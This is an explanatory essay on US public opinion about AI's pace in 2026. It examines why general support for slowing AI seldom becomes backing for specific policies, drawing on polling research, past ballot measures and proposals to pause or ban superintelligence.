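# Why general public support for slowing AI rarely becomes backing for specific policies

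## General attitudes to AI's pace and preferences about particular policies

In 2026, four polling organizations found that most adults in the United States think artificial intelligence is developing too fast. American legislatures have nonetheless passed few laws that slow AI down or restrict it, for several possible reasons. People who worry about AI in general may oppose a particular rule. They may like the rule at first, then stop supporting it when they hear its downsides. Or they may keep supporting it, but the issue decides no elections and legislatures don't act. There is also evidence against the premise that support for slowing AI rarely extends to specific policies. Some specific rules on AI have more support in polls than a general slowdown does, and in November 2026 voters approved nearly all the local limits on data centers (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on)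 that were on the ballot. Most of the evidence is American, and the pattern may be different in other countries.

Political scientists use *symbolic preference* for a stance toward a general idea or label, such as "conservative" or "AI should slow down", and *operational preference* for a position on a particular program, rule or spending decision. The polls on AI's pace measure symbolic preferences, which commit people to little when it comes to specific policies.

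### The "too fast" polls of 2026

In February, Pew Research Center (2026), an American survey organization, asked 5,119 adults "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." and offered four endings. Sixty-three percent chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% said they were not sure. Pew rotated the order of "too quickly" and "too slowly", so the gap between them is not due to one always being listed first.

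Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in January, about three-quarters of them by telephone. Six in ten thought the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it too slow. The highest figure came in May, when the survey firm YouGov and *The Economist* asked 1,549 adult citizens "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and 71% answered that it was moving too fast (Economist/YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later they asked 1,604 citizens a slightly different question, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", and 65% were on the "too quickly" side (Economist/YouGov, 2026).

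The most recent of these polls comes from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 27% thought the pace was about right.

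| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Jan. 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | 60% | 30% | 6% | no figure given |
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | no such option |
| Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
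| Labow, for AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | no figure given |

The fall in "too fast" answers from 71% to 65% within a month probably reflects a change in the answer options rather than a cooling of opinion. YouGov offered no "don't know" option in early May but added one at the end of the month, and 12% chose it. Excluding those people raises the later figure to 74%, and the same calculation gives 75% for Pew's poll. Across the three polls, about seven in ten people with a view, or slightly more, say "too fast". A difference of six or eight points between headline figures can therefore come entirely from how a pollster treats the undecided.

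Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say AI is moving "too quickly", though polls differ on the size of the gap between the parties. Labow reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. YouGov (2026) put the early-May figures at 77% and 68%. For the later poll, YouGov reported 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, with independents the least likely to agree, at 59%.

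This is about as solid as survey findings on a new technology get, but it is a finding about a feeling. People can sincerely feel that something is moving too fast without wanting anyone to act. A respondent who tells Pew that AI is advancing too quickly has not endorsed a law, an agency or a delay, accepted higher prices, or said who should slow down.

Polls also leave it unclear what respondents want slowed. Fox reported on the *use* of AI, Pew and YouGov asked about its *advance*, and AP-NORC asked about its *development*. A parent who thinks schools adopted chatbots too hastily can answer "too fast" to all of them. A rule on schools would address that complaint, but a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power a company may use to train an AI model, might have nothing to do with it. When Pew Research Center asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots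 or science fiction, while less than half a percent mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Proposals to slow AI mostly concern training and releasing the most powerful new models, which is not what many people have in mind when a pollster says "AI".

Related questions are also vague. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% not as fast. Because the question was about expectations, someone pleased by the pace could give the same answer as someone frightened by it. In June, 52% of adults interviewed by Pew Research Center (2026) felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited, and 37% felt both equally. If opinion held steady between February and June, at least a tenth of adults think AI is developing too fast without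 being more concerned than excited about it, and their objection to the pace may be mild.

AP-NORC also asked about the government's priorities, which are a step closer to policy. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents could endorse all of these goals without deciding, as lawmakers must, how much innovation to give up for how much control. Polls on halting AI development outright are closer still to policy. In one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until safety is proven.

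### Symbolic and operational preferences

Scholars of American politics have long observed that people can favor one thing in general and another in particular. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril described the pattern in 1967, and Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Ideology in America*, found that it persisted: Americans are more likely to call themselves conservative than liberal, yet they want the government to do more, and spend more, on a variety of social problems. Ellis and Stimson call the public "symbolically conservative" and "operationally liberal". A chapter of the book, *The Operational-Symbolic Disconnect*, compares measures of symbolic and operational ideology over time and finds that they give clear but conflicting indications of what kind of government citizens want.

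A "conflicted conservative" is someone who takes the conservative label but holds liberal views on policy. *Ideological Labels in America*, by Claassen, Tucker and Smith, reports an analysis by Ellis and Stimson in which 80% of self-described conservatives took mostly liberal positions on one of two broad groups of issues. Only a little over a quarter of self-described liberals did not hold liberal positions on both groups. Claassen and colleagues also ran their own survey, which asked people for their position on each of 14 issues and the label they would give that position. Over 30% of Americans were conflicted conservatives, most often on education and welfare spending, and 20% were conflicted liberals.

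The size of these groups depends a lot on how they are measured. Popp and Rudolph, whose work Claassen and colleagues discuss, used different measures and found slightly more conflicted liberals (13%) than conflicted conservatives (10%). Some political scientists doubt that there is any paradox. Americans' economic views correlate only modestly with their moral or cultural views, so a person with mixed views who has to choose one label will look inconsistent whichever they choose.

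Ellis and Stimson explain the mismatch by what the label means to the people who choose it. Many Americans associate "conservative" with religious faith, patriotism and temperate habits, and they pick it for those reasons when a pollster asks about politics. Politicians reinforce the pattern because Republicans use the word "conservative" freely, while Democrats tend to avoid "liberal" and talk about particular programs. On this account, both halves of the paradox are real and lasting rather than accidents of survey wording.

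In this literature, public support for government action rose when questions became more specific. People who disliked the idea of liberal government wanted more of what it does when asked about individual programs. Citing Free and Cantril to show that detail reduces support for government action therefore reverses their result.

A political label can also be more popular than the policies that go with it. A politician who campaigned as a conservative and then proposed cutting education would have lost part of their majority, because the label was popular but the cut was not. Advocates of slowing AI share something with both conservatives and liberals. Their general goal is popular, like the conservative label, but their policies are government programs, like those of liberals, and Americans have often liked such programs better in particular than in the abstract. The analogy to AI is loose,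 because calling oneself a conservative can be part of an identity that lasts for decades, whereas a view on the pace of AI is an opinion about something most people started paying attention to recently. The older research supports the modest conclusion that general attitudes and specific positions can differ in either direction, so a pollster has to measure both.

Opinion on AI resembles the original paradox quite closely in one respect. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About a month later, 74% told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI's use, up from 69% the year before. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that at least four in ten Americans think the government should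 do more of a job they don't trust it to do well. This looks a lot like distrusting government in the abstract while wanting what it might provide.

### Why stated opinions can be weak

A different tradition in political science is more skeptical about what people tell pollsters. Its founding text, Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), examined how well one could predict a person's opinions from their other opinions. Converse called this predictability "constraint", and it is high among politicians. If a legislator insists on cutting taxes and balancing the budget, one can guess with fair success that the same legislator opposes expanding welfare services. But a voter who backs that legislator for the tax cuts may want more welfare, and Converse pointed out that American adults who favored expanding welfare services tended to be *more* insistent on lower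 taxes.

People who follow AI policy closely connect "too fast" with specific policies, perhaps licensing or a moratorium (a temporary legal halt). Converse argued that people learn which ideas go together mostly from others, who present them as a package. It is hard to see where the public would have learned such a package for AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that in October, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage. In the same AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. Voters looking for cues about which policies "too fast" implies would therefore find few, and would find those confusing.

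Converse also compared the answers that the same people gave in repeated interviews, and found that many changed sides in a pattern hard to distinguish from chance. One interpretation is that many respondents had no settled opinion and gave one only because an interviewer asked. Such answers can't account for the whole "too fast" majority, because people choosing at random would spread themselves over the options, and almost nobody chooses "too slowly". But the total could stay at 64% from poll to poll while a fair number of people move in and out of that majority. None of the surveys in the table followed the same respondents over time, so they can't rule this out.

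Acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are shown, can also skew results. The pace polls are fairly safe from it because they offer several answers, none of which is a plain "yes". The risk is greater when a pollster describes a law and asks whether people support it. In the survey that produced the 65% figure, Economist/YouGov also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with five statements about AI. Sixty-five percent agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we cannot yet imagine, a line adapted from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fifty-four percent agreed with a line from Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI will change jobs much as earlier tools did and let people do more.

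At least 30% of the sample said both that AI is advancing too quickly and that they shared Pichai's optimism about its direction. These views do not contradict each other, and the overlap doesn't demonstrate acquiescence. Respondents were also willing to disagree. Only 22% accepted the claim, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, and 50% rejected it. Still, campaigns for and against AI regulation could each find a majority in the same survey that appears to support them. Pollsters can guard against this problem with a *forced choice*, a question that makes people pick between two stated options instead of approving or rejecting one.

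The weakness that probably matters most for policy is that the pollsters asked about pace without mentioning a cost or a competing aim. A *trade-off question* states what a policy would cost or what would be given up for it. In March, the polling firm RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question for the Napolitan News Service (2026). Voters chose whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Forty-three percent chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% were not sure.

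The cautious side still led, but with 43% rather than a majority, and almost a quarter of voters had no answer, compared with 16% on Pew's question about pace. Most polls show Republicans less troubled than Democrats by AI's pace, but here 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats were more worried about limited regulation. The subgroups are small enough that this difference may be noise, but the 22-point gap that AP-NORC found in the other direction did not appear. The difference between AP-NORC's 64% and RMG's 43% doesn't show that presenting a trade-off reduced support, because AP-NORC asked about speed and RMG about risk. A proper test would ask comparable groups the same question with and without the trade-off.

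People who want AI slowed may still reject any particular policy for doing so because they distrust the government to carry it out. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, slightly more than the share who thought AI's use was moving too quickly. According to Gottfried and colleagues, Democrats have now become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats are also the most likely to say AI is moving "too fast", though this overlap between worry and distrust may change when Republicans no longer hold the White House.

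### Three steps from an attitude to a law

Support for slowing AI can shrink or grow between a general attitude and stated support for a named policy, and again between stated support and votes or laws. As an invented example, suppose that a state considers a ballot measure requiring any company that finishes training a large AI model to wait ninety days before selling access to it. The percentages given for this measure are also invented.

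A hypothetical example shows how a state ballot measure imposing a ninety-day wait on AI companies could fail even if 65 of 100 adults think AI is moving too fast. In this unfavorable case, only 47 of those 65 support the measure when a pollster describes it. Some of the other 18 distrust the state to enforce the wait, while others are worried about chatbots in schools and don't see how ninety days would help. Of the 35 who don't think AI is moving too fast, 8 support the measure because a short wait sounds prudent, which brings total support to 55%. Support falls to 44% when the pollster adds that companies in other states would not have to wait. Half the adults vote on election day, and because opponents care more, 20 vote yes and 30 vote no, leaving the measure with 40% of the vote.

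In a favorable case, 65 of 100 people think AI is moving too fast. Of these, 58 support the measure, as do 16 of the other 35, so total support is 74%. When the pollster mentions that the alternative is for companies to keep deciding for themselves when a model is ready, support rises to 77%. In this case the supporters are the ones who care about the issue, so 42 of them vote, compared with 8 opponents, and the measure passes with 84% of the vote.

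| Invented figures | Bad run | Good run |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI is moving too fast | 65% | 65% |
| Support the ninety-day wait | 55% | 74% |
| Support it after hearing a cost (bad run) or the alternative (good run) | 44% | 77% |
| Share of votes cast | 40% | 84% |

The general attitude is the same in both columns. If the measure went through the state legislature instead, the last row would disappear. A committee chair could block a bill that 77% of the state supports and face no political consequences if few of those people rank AI high among the issues they vote on (political scientists call this *salience*). A bill with 44% support could pass if that 44% included the people legislators hear from.

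The totals also don't show how many people support one but not the other. In the bad run, support for the measure is 10 points lower than support for slowing AI, but 18 people support slowing AI and not the measure, while 8 support the measure and not slowing AI. Toplines from two different surveys can't show this, so a pollster has to ask the same respondents both questions and publish a cross-tabulation of the answers, much as Claassen and colleagues did with political labels and positions.

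It is even harder to infer policy preferences from election results, because those also depend on who votes. Suppose all 65 worried adults supported the ninety-day wait despite its cost, and the other 35 opposed it. If 20 of the 65 and 30 of the 35 voted, the measure would again get 40%, the same as in the bad run, even though nobody had changed their mind about the policy.

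## Earlier ballot measures and reforms that lost their majorities

The invented ninety-day measure could lose its majority once a pollster mentioned a cost and opponents turned out in greater numbers. Four real policies outside AI have had similar trouble. Three went to a vote: California's Proposition 37 (2012), which would have required labels on genetically modified food; Washington State's Initiative 1631 (2018), a fee on carbon emissions; and California's Proposition 40 (2026), a one-time tax on billionaires. The fourth, a single government health insurance plan for all Americans, has never faced a national vote, but pollsters have tested for years how arguments affect support for it.

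A proposal that polls well may lose for at least five reasons. Voters may have learned what it would cost. Opponents may have paid for enough advertising to change voters' minds. A trusted politician or party may have opposed it. Undecided voters may have preferred to keep the existing law. Or the proposal may never have had a lead, because the pollster interviewed an unrepresentative sample or described the proposal too favorably. These explanations overlap, since voters often learn about a cost from an opponent's advertisement.

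### How support usually moves during a campaign

Political consultants in California have a saying that support for a ballot measure always goes down. Jarvis (2013), in *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions*, tested this on 89 California propositions from 1998 to 2010, using Field Poll surveys that read people the official ballot wording. On average, the "yes" share on election day was nearly 11 points lower than among decided voters in the first poll. Fourteen propositions did better than their first poll, usually by only a few points, while 17 did worse by more than 20.

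When undecided respondents are kept in the total, however, the "yes" percentage in the first poll differs from the final "yes" vote by only 1.4 points on average, while opposition grows by almost 18. So a typical measure's overall support barely changes, and the "no" side picks up most of the undecided people who end up voting. On this pattern, a measure that leads by 52% to 28% in its first poll would finish at about 52%, a narrow win. Of the 46 propositions with more than 50% support in their first poll, 20 failed.

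Jarvis also compared each measure's first poll with its last, which doesn't depend on who turned out to vote. Support fell for 61 propositions and held steady or rose for 22. The clearest exception was Proposition 57 in 2004, a bond to finance state debt, which began with 33% in favor and won 63% of the vote. Proposition 8, the 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, also passed after trailing in its first poll, but Jarvis attributes this to Field's polls, which tended to underestimate support for such bans.

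Among the propositions that Field polled three times, most of the decline came in the last month, when support among people with an opinion fell by 10 to 15 points. The number of polls predicted the size of the drop, but the number of days before the election didn't. Pollsters return more often to contested measures, so this suggests that campaigns cause the decline. The evidence is indirect, and Jarvis, whose paper is a preliminary conference draft, admits that the number of polls is a poor measure of campaigning.

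In other countries' referendums, undecided voters also tend to move toward the status quo or the less risky option near the end of a campaign, a pattern called "LeDuc's Law" after the Canadian political scientist Lawrence LeDuc. The Conversation's *Why did Britain vote for change* discusses the 2016 vote to leave the European Union as an exception, and there are many others. Elections Etc's *Do people tend to vote against change in referendums* (2016) reported that change won the most votes in 69% of referendums. Only 106 of the 268 passed, because many countries also require a minimum turnout or a minimum share of the whole electorate. In Italy in 1999, 91.5% of voters backed a change that failed because turnout was just under half. The preference for existing law is thus a tendency among undecided voters, and most electorates will vote for change on the right question. Governments may hold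 referendums when they expect to win, so the 69% figure might not apply to measures that campaigners put on the ballot.

In *Demanding Choices* (1998), Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan argued that voting "no" is a reasonable default for people who lack information, and that many voters rely on cues about who supports a measure. Petitpas and Sciarini, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (2025), describe an example from Arthur Lupia's research in which voters who knew little about insurance policy, but knew what the big insurance companies recommended, could vote much as well-informed people did.

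Petitpas and Sciarini then tried to observe how voters take in party cues and arguments during a campaign. Every day for the last forty days of each campaign, they surveyed a fresh sample of voters about two Californian measures on sports betting in 2022 and two Swiss referendums in 2023. In all four campaigns, voters became better able to take a side on the arguments. They also got better at naming their own party's recommendation, but in California most of the answers were still wrong the day before the election. Party cues were apparently not reaching voters very well there, although people can vote with their party without knowing its position. The two betting measures also show the limits of spending in favor of a proposal. The campaigns cost $400 million in total, a record for California, but 67% of voters rejected one measure and 82% rejected the other.

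A cue from one prominent person can have a bigger effect. In Canada's 1992 constitutional referendum, support for "yes" fell sharply after former prime minister Pierre Trudeau denounced the proposal. Owen's *Messages, Messengers, and Mechanisms of Influence* examined whether voters were responding to Trudeau's arguments or to Trudeau himself. The two are hard to separate even with a single speaker and a clear date, both of which most campaigns lack.

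### Proposition 37: labels on genetically modified food

In September 2012, a University of Southern California and *Los Angeles Times* poll of 1,504 registered voters found 61% in favor of Proposition 37, a measure to require labeling of genetically modified foods, and 25% opposed. The poll's director, Dan Schnur, said it would take "a very well-funded opposition campaign" to overcome people's gut reaction to the words "genetically modified food" (East County Magazine, *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods Has Broad Support*, 2012).

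Such a campaign began within weeks. By late October opponents had raised $41 million, much of it from biotechnology and food companies, while supporters had raised $6.7 million, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*. Monsanto gave $8.1 million and DuPont $5.4 million, according to CalCoastNews' *GMO prop drops in poll as spending against soars* (2012). Doctors, scientists and farmers criticized the measure's exemptions in television advertisements and warned of higher grocery bills. Opponents put the increase at $400 a year per family, a report from the UC Davis School of Law noted, while supporters said labels would cost shoppers nothing.

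When USC and the *Los Angeles Times* polled again in mid-October, 44% supported the measure and 42% opposed it. Voters then rejected it by 51.4% to 48.6%. Among decided voters, support fell from 71% in September to 48.6% on election day, about twice the average drop that Jarvis found.

Support for Proposition 37 fell in October because, on balance, supporters became opponents. Between the two USC polls, "yes" lost 17 points and "no" gained 17, while the undecided share was 14% in both. Some people may have moved in and out of the undecided group, but the drop was not a result of undecided voters choosing "no" out of caution. The early lead was not a polling error either, because a separate series of polls by Pepperdine University and the California Business Roundtable, a business group, also found support above 60% in September.

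The September pollsters also told voters that regulating labels could cost the state from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $1 million a year, and that lawsuits might add to this. Support then fell from 62% to 56%, about a third of the drop that followed over the next month. But the sum was tiny for a state of California's size, and people may care far more about $400 on their own grocery bill. Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist who had studied this question, wrote in *Prop 37 Appears to Be Losing Support* (2012) that people's acceptance of the measure depended on how much they expected labels to cost, and that negative advertisements moved them much more than positive ones.

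Learning the cost and paid opposition are therefore both plausible causes, but they can't be separated here because voters mostly heard about grocery bills from the opposition's advertisements. Supporters may also have lost votes by waiting until the last days of October to begin their television campaign. Non-GMO Report's *Proposition 37 News* (2012), from a publication that favored labeling, noted that a late Pepperdine poll with 39% for the measure and 50.5% against was taken before the supporters' advertisements aired. The final vote was closer than that poll, so the advertisements may have won some people back, or the poll may have understated support.

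### Initiative 1631: Washington's carbon fee

Initiative 1631 would have charged large polluters and sellers of fossil fuels based on the carbon content of the fuel, and spent most of the money on clean energy and transportation. Cascade PBS's *Poll: Nation's first carbon fee leading among voters* (2018) reported that a Crosscut/Elway poll in early October 2018 found 50% in favor, 36% opposed and 14% undecided. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Washington could be the first state to charge for carbon emissions* quoted the pollster, Stuart Elway, as saying "There's no cushion." Of the 90 initiatives Elway had polled on, only 16 had passed after drawing less than 50% in October.

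Opponents of Washington's 2018 carbon fee initiative said it would increase gasoline prices without reducing global emissions. They raised $31.6 million, including $13.15 million from BP America, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)*. Supporters had raised $15.3 million by the end of October, according to *People power vs corporate funds tested Washington carbon fee vote* by Audubon, a conservation group that contributed to the "yes" side. Inside Climate News' *Big Oil Has Spent Millions of Dollars to Stop a Carbon Fee* gave estimates of $159 to $440 per household for the first year. About 57% of voters rejected the initiative.

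Prominent endorsements don't explain this defeat very well, because many of them supported the measure. Scientific American listed Governor Jay Inslee, Microsoft and Bill Gates among the supporters, along with environmental, labor and minority groups. Two years earlier, a carbon tax without that unity got 40% in Elway's October poll and won about 41% of the vote. The 2018 version had a broader coalition and a friendlier name ("fee" instead of "tax"). It did 10 points better in the October poll but only two or three points better on election day.

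Much of the extra support may have been soft, with a little over 40% of the state's voters willing to back a price on carbon however campaigners packaged it. Or the new coalition may have won people over, and $31 million of opposition advertising lost them again. Support may also have been below 50% all along, since the poll had only 400 respondents and a margin of error of five points. The poll was taken after the opposition campaign had begun, so it can't show how much support there was beforehand. This makes Initiative 1631 much weaker evidence than Proposition 37 about what changed voters' minds, or whether many changed them at all.

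### Single-payer health insurance, one argument at a time

There has been no national vote or single campaign on single-payer insurance, but KFF, a health policy research organization, has asked people whether they would still support the plan if they heard that it would have a particular effect. In September 2026, 66% of adults favored a national plan, "sometimes called Medicare-for-all", up from 53% in October 2020 and a record in KFF's polling (KFF, *Current and Historical Public Opinion on Medicare-for-All*, 2026). In January 2019, 56% were in favor and 42% opposed (Kirzinger, Muñana and Brodie, *KFF Health Tracking Poll*, 2019).

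| What respondents heard about the plan | In favor, January 2019 | In favor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 56% | 66% |
| It would make health insurance a right | 71% | 76% |
| It would end premiums and cut out-of-pocket costs | 67% | about 75% |
| It would eliminate private insurance companies | 37% | no figure given |
| It would raise taxes | 37% | 35% |
| It would threaten the current Medicare program | 32% | 38% |
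| It would delay some tests and treatments | 26% | 24% |

The 2019 percentages for each argument come from KFF's slides, and the 2026 percentages come from a KFF news alert. Initial support for the plan grew by ten points between the two polls, but support after respondents heard about higher taxes or delays did not grow. The plan's new supporters seem to drop their support when they hear a drawback.

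Paid opposition can't explain these drops, because the survey contained no advertisements. Learning about the cost might explain them, but in 2019, 77% of the public already expected the plan to mean higher taxes. Only the other 23% could have learned this from the question, and support fell by 19 points. For learning to explain the whole drop, more than four-fifths of that 23% would have to be supporters who changed their minds. More likely, some people already knew about the taxes but hadn't given them much weight until the interviewer mentioned them.

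Learning could explain more of the lost support in the 2026 figures. Forty-eight percent of supporters, or about 32% of all adults, expected to pay more in taxes themselves. That is close to the 35% of adults who stayed in favor when the question mentioned taxes, and they may be largely the same people. Many people also misunderstood what would happen to private insurance, so an advertisement about it would tell them something new. Most single-payer proposals would replace private insurance, yet 57% of privately insured adults, and seven in ten of those who supported the plan, thought they would probably keep their current coverage.

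KFF's questions probably exaggerate what would happen in a real debate, because they present one effect at a time with no reply. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, described drawbacks and benefits together. It said the plan would eliminate most private insurance and replace premiums with higher taxes, but would also cover everyone and end most out-of-pocket costs. Support fell from 65% to 63%. However, the firm's first description had already mentioned that the plan would replace most private insurance, so the plan may have lost some wary respondents' support before the test began. Becker's *A new wording test on 'Medicare for All'* (2026) reported a larger effect. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 33 points when the pollster described automatic enrollment and didn't mention funding, but by only 11 points when the pollster said the plan would replace private insurance and raise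 federal taxes.

The only real debate in KFF's series lowered support less than the hypothetical arguments did. Democratic presidential candidates argued over Medicare-for-all at length in 2019 and 2020, and support afterwards was 53%, three points lower than in January 2019. Support might fall much further in an election on the plan itself. In the Daily Herald's *Poll: Support for "Medicare-for-all" fluctuates with details*, Robert Blendon, a Harvard professor who reviewed the 2019 results, said taxes would be the fundamental issue. He pointed to Vermont and Colorado, where single-payer efforts failed over tax increases.

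Some of the headline support may not reflect much of an opinion. In November 2017, Gallup let respondents say they didn't know enough about Medicare-for-all, and 61% did, while 17% were in favor and 21% were opposed. Support also depends on what a policy is called. In a 2017 poll by Politico and Harvard, 45% wanted a "single-payer system" but 66% wanted a "taxpayer-funded national plan like Medicare", so a popular name more than made up for the mention of taxpayers.

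### Proposition 40: a tax on billionaires

California voters rejected Proposition 40 even though it would not have directly raised taxes on ordinary households. The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of Californians with more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and some retirement assets, and directed 90% of the money to health care. Its sponsor, the union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, said hospitals and clinics needed the revenue to make up for federal cuts. When the Associated Press called the result, with 83% of votes counted, 53.8% were against the measure, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026).

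Silicon Valley billionaires largely paid for the opposition to Proposition 40, California's billionaire tax. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* (Bradley, 2026) reported that they were spending $1 million a day in the weeks before the election. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax and warned that it could drive wealthy residents out of the state. CBS News reported that the campaign split traditional allies, so Democratic voters looking for guidance would have found prominent people on both sides.

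Voters also had other reasons for caution. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, argued that the result fits a long record of Californians using the ballot to reject or limit taxes. All these influences pushed in the same direction, so a single election result can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show whether Proposition 40 ever had majority support. Establishing that it had a majority and lost it would take an early poll using the ballot wording, followed by later ones, as with Proposition 37.

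| Measure | Early poll, for and against | Money | "Yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 37 | 61% to 25% (September 2012) | $41 million against, $6.7 million for, by late October | 48.6% |
| Initiative 1631 | 50% to 36% (October 2018) | $31.6 million against, $15.3 million for | about 43% |
| Proposition 40 | no figure given | more than 10 to 1 against | about 46%, with 83% counted |

Initiative 1631 did worst even though it had the smallest spending disadvantage, about two to one, so spending alone doesn't explain the results. Three elections in two states are too few to show how much money matters, and opponents may spend most where they fear losing. The initiative's carbon fee would have raised the price of gasoline, which most voters buy every week, and that may have mattered more than advertising spending.

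### What would have to be true of AI measures

For a measure to slow AI to lose its majority as Proposition 37 did, much of its early support would have to come from people who haven't considered the drawbacks. The polls on AI's pace can't rule this out, since they don't mention any drawbacks. Opponents would also need money to advertise, which the technology industry has. Scripps News' *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it* (2026) reports that prominent tech leaders were among those who paid to defeat Proposition 40. Finally, supporters would have to leave the opponents' claims unanswered, as the labeling campaign did until the last days of October.

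Opponents would then need to point to a drawback that voters believe and care about. Higher grocery prices, gasoline prices and taxes are easy to put in an advertisement. The usual objections to slowing AI, that China might take the lead or that useful inventions might come later, are harder to connect to a household bill. With data centers, a message about household costs can even help the side that wants to restrict construction. In a January 2026 poll by Public First for Politico, 37% supported a data center in their area and 28% opposed it. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reported that nearly a third of those supporters changed their minds if it would cost local households $5 a month. At $50 a month, only a third of the original supporters remained, or about 12% of all respondents.

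Cues would also have to favor the opponents, or at least be mixed. Cues on AI are still mixed, so a governor or party that took a clear side on a particular measure could have a lot of influence.

Finally, undecided voters would have to see "no" as the cautious choice. LeDuc's Law describes a drift toward the status quo or the less risky option. These were plausibly the same for food labels, carbon fees and new taxes, but they may differ for AI. A "no" vote would keep the law as it is while the technology went on changing, and someone nervous about that change could reasonably think "yes" is the safer vote.

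## Proposals to pause or ban advanced AI

A pause or ban is the most direct way to act on the feeling that AI is moving too fast, and most Americans back one when a pollster describes it on its own or sets it against having no rules at all. The AI Policy Institute reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the strictest policies seems to hold when a poll names the policy and to shrink when it also offers a milder alternative. It is harder to tell whether support would hold if a poll stated a policy's downsides, because questions that mention downsides rarely include one that respondents would bear themselves.

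### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. No leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute organized a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task). The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that companies could do so safely.

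In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, cited both documents in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214). In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed restricting AI development itself through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

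| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar's pause, September 2026 | Development of advanced AI | Once a new federal agency has safety rules in place |
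| Sanders and Casar's ban, September 2026 | Development and release of superintelligence | Never |

The last proposal may never have been formally introduced as a bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming" on September 3. Sanders and Casar unveiled it on September 23, and Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), described it that day as still unnumbered. A bill gets its number when a member formally introduces it, so the proposal, unlike the data center bill, had apparently not been introduced by then, though it had sponsors and a published summary. Even a numbered bill would lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

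Under the proposal, companies would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before releasing the system to the public. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies that broke it would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

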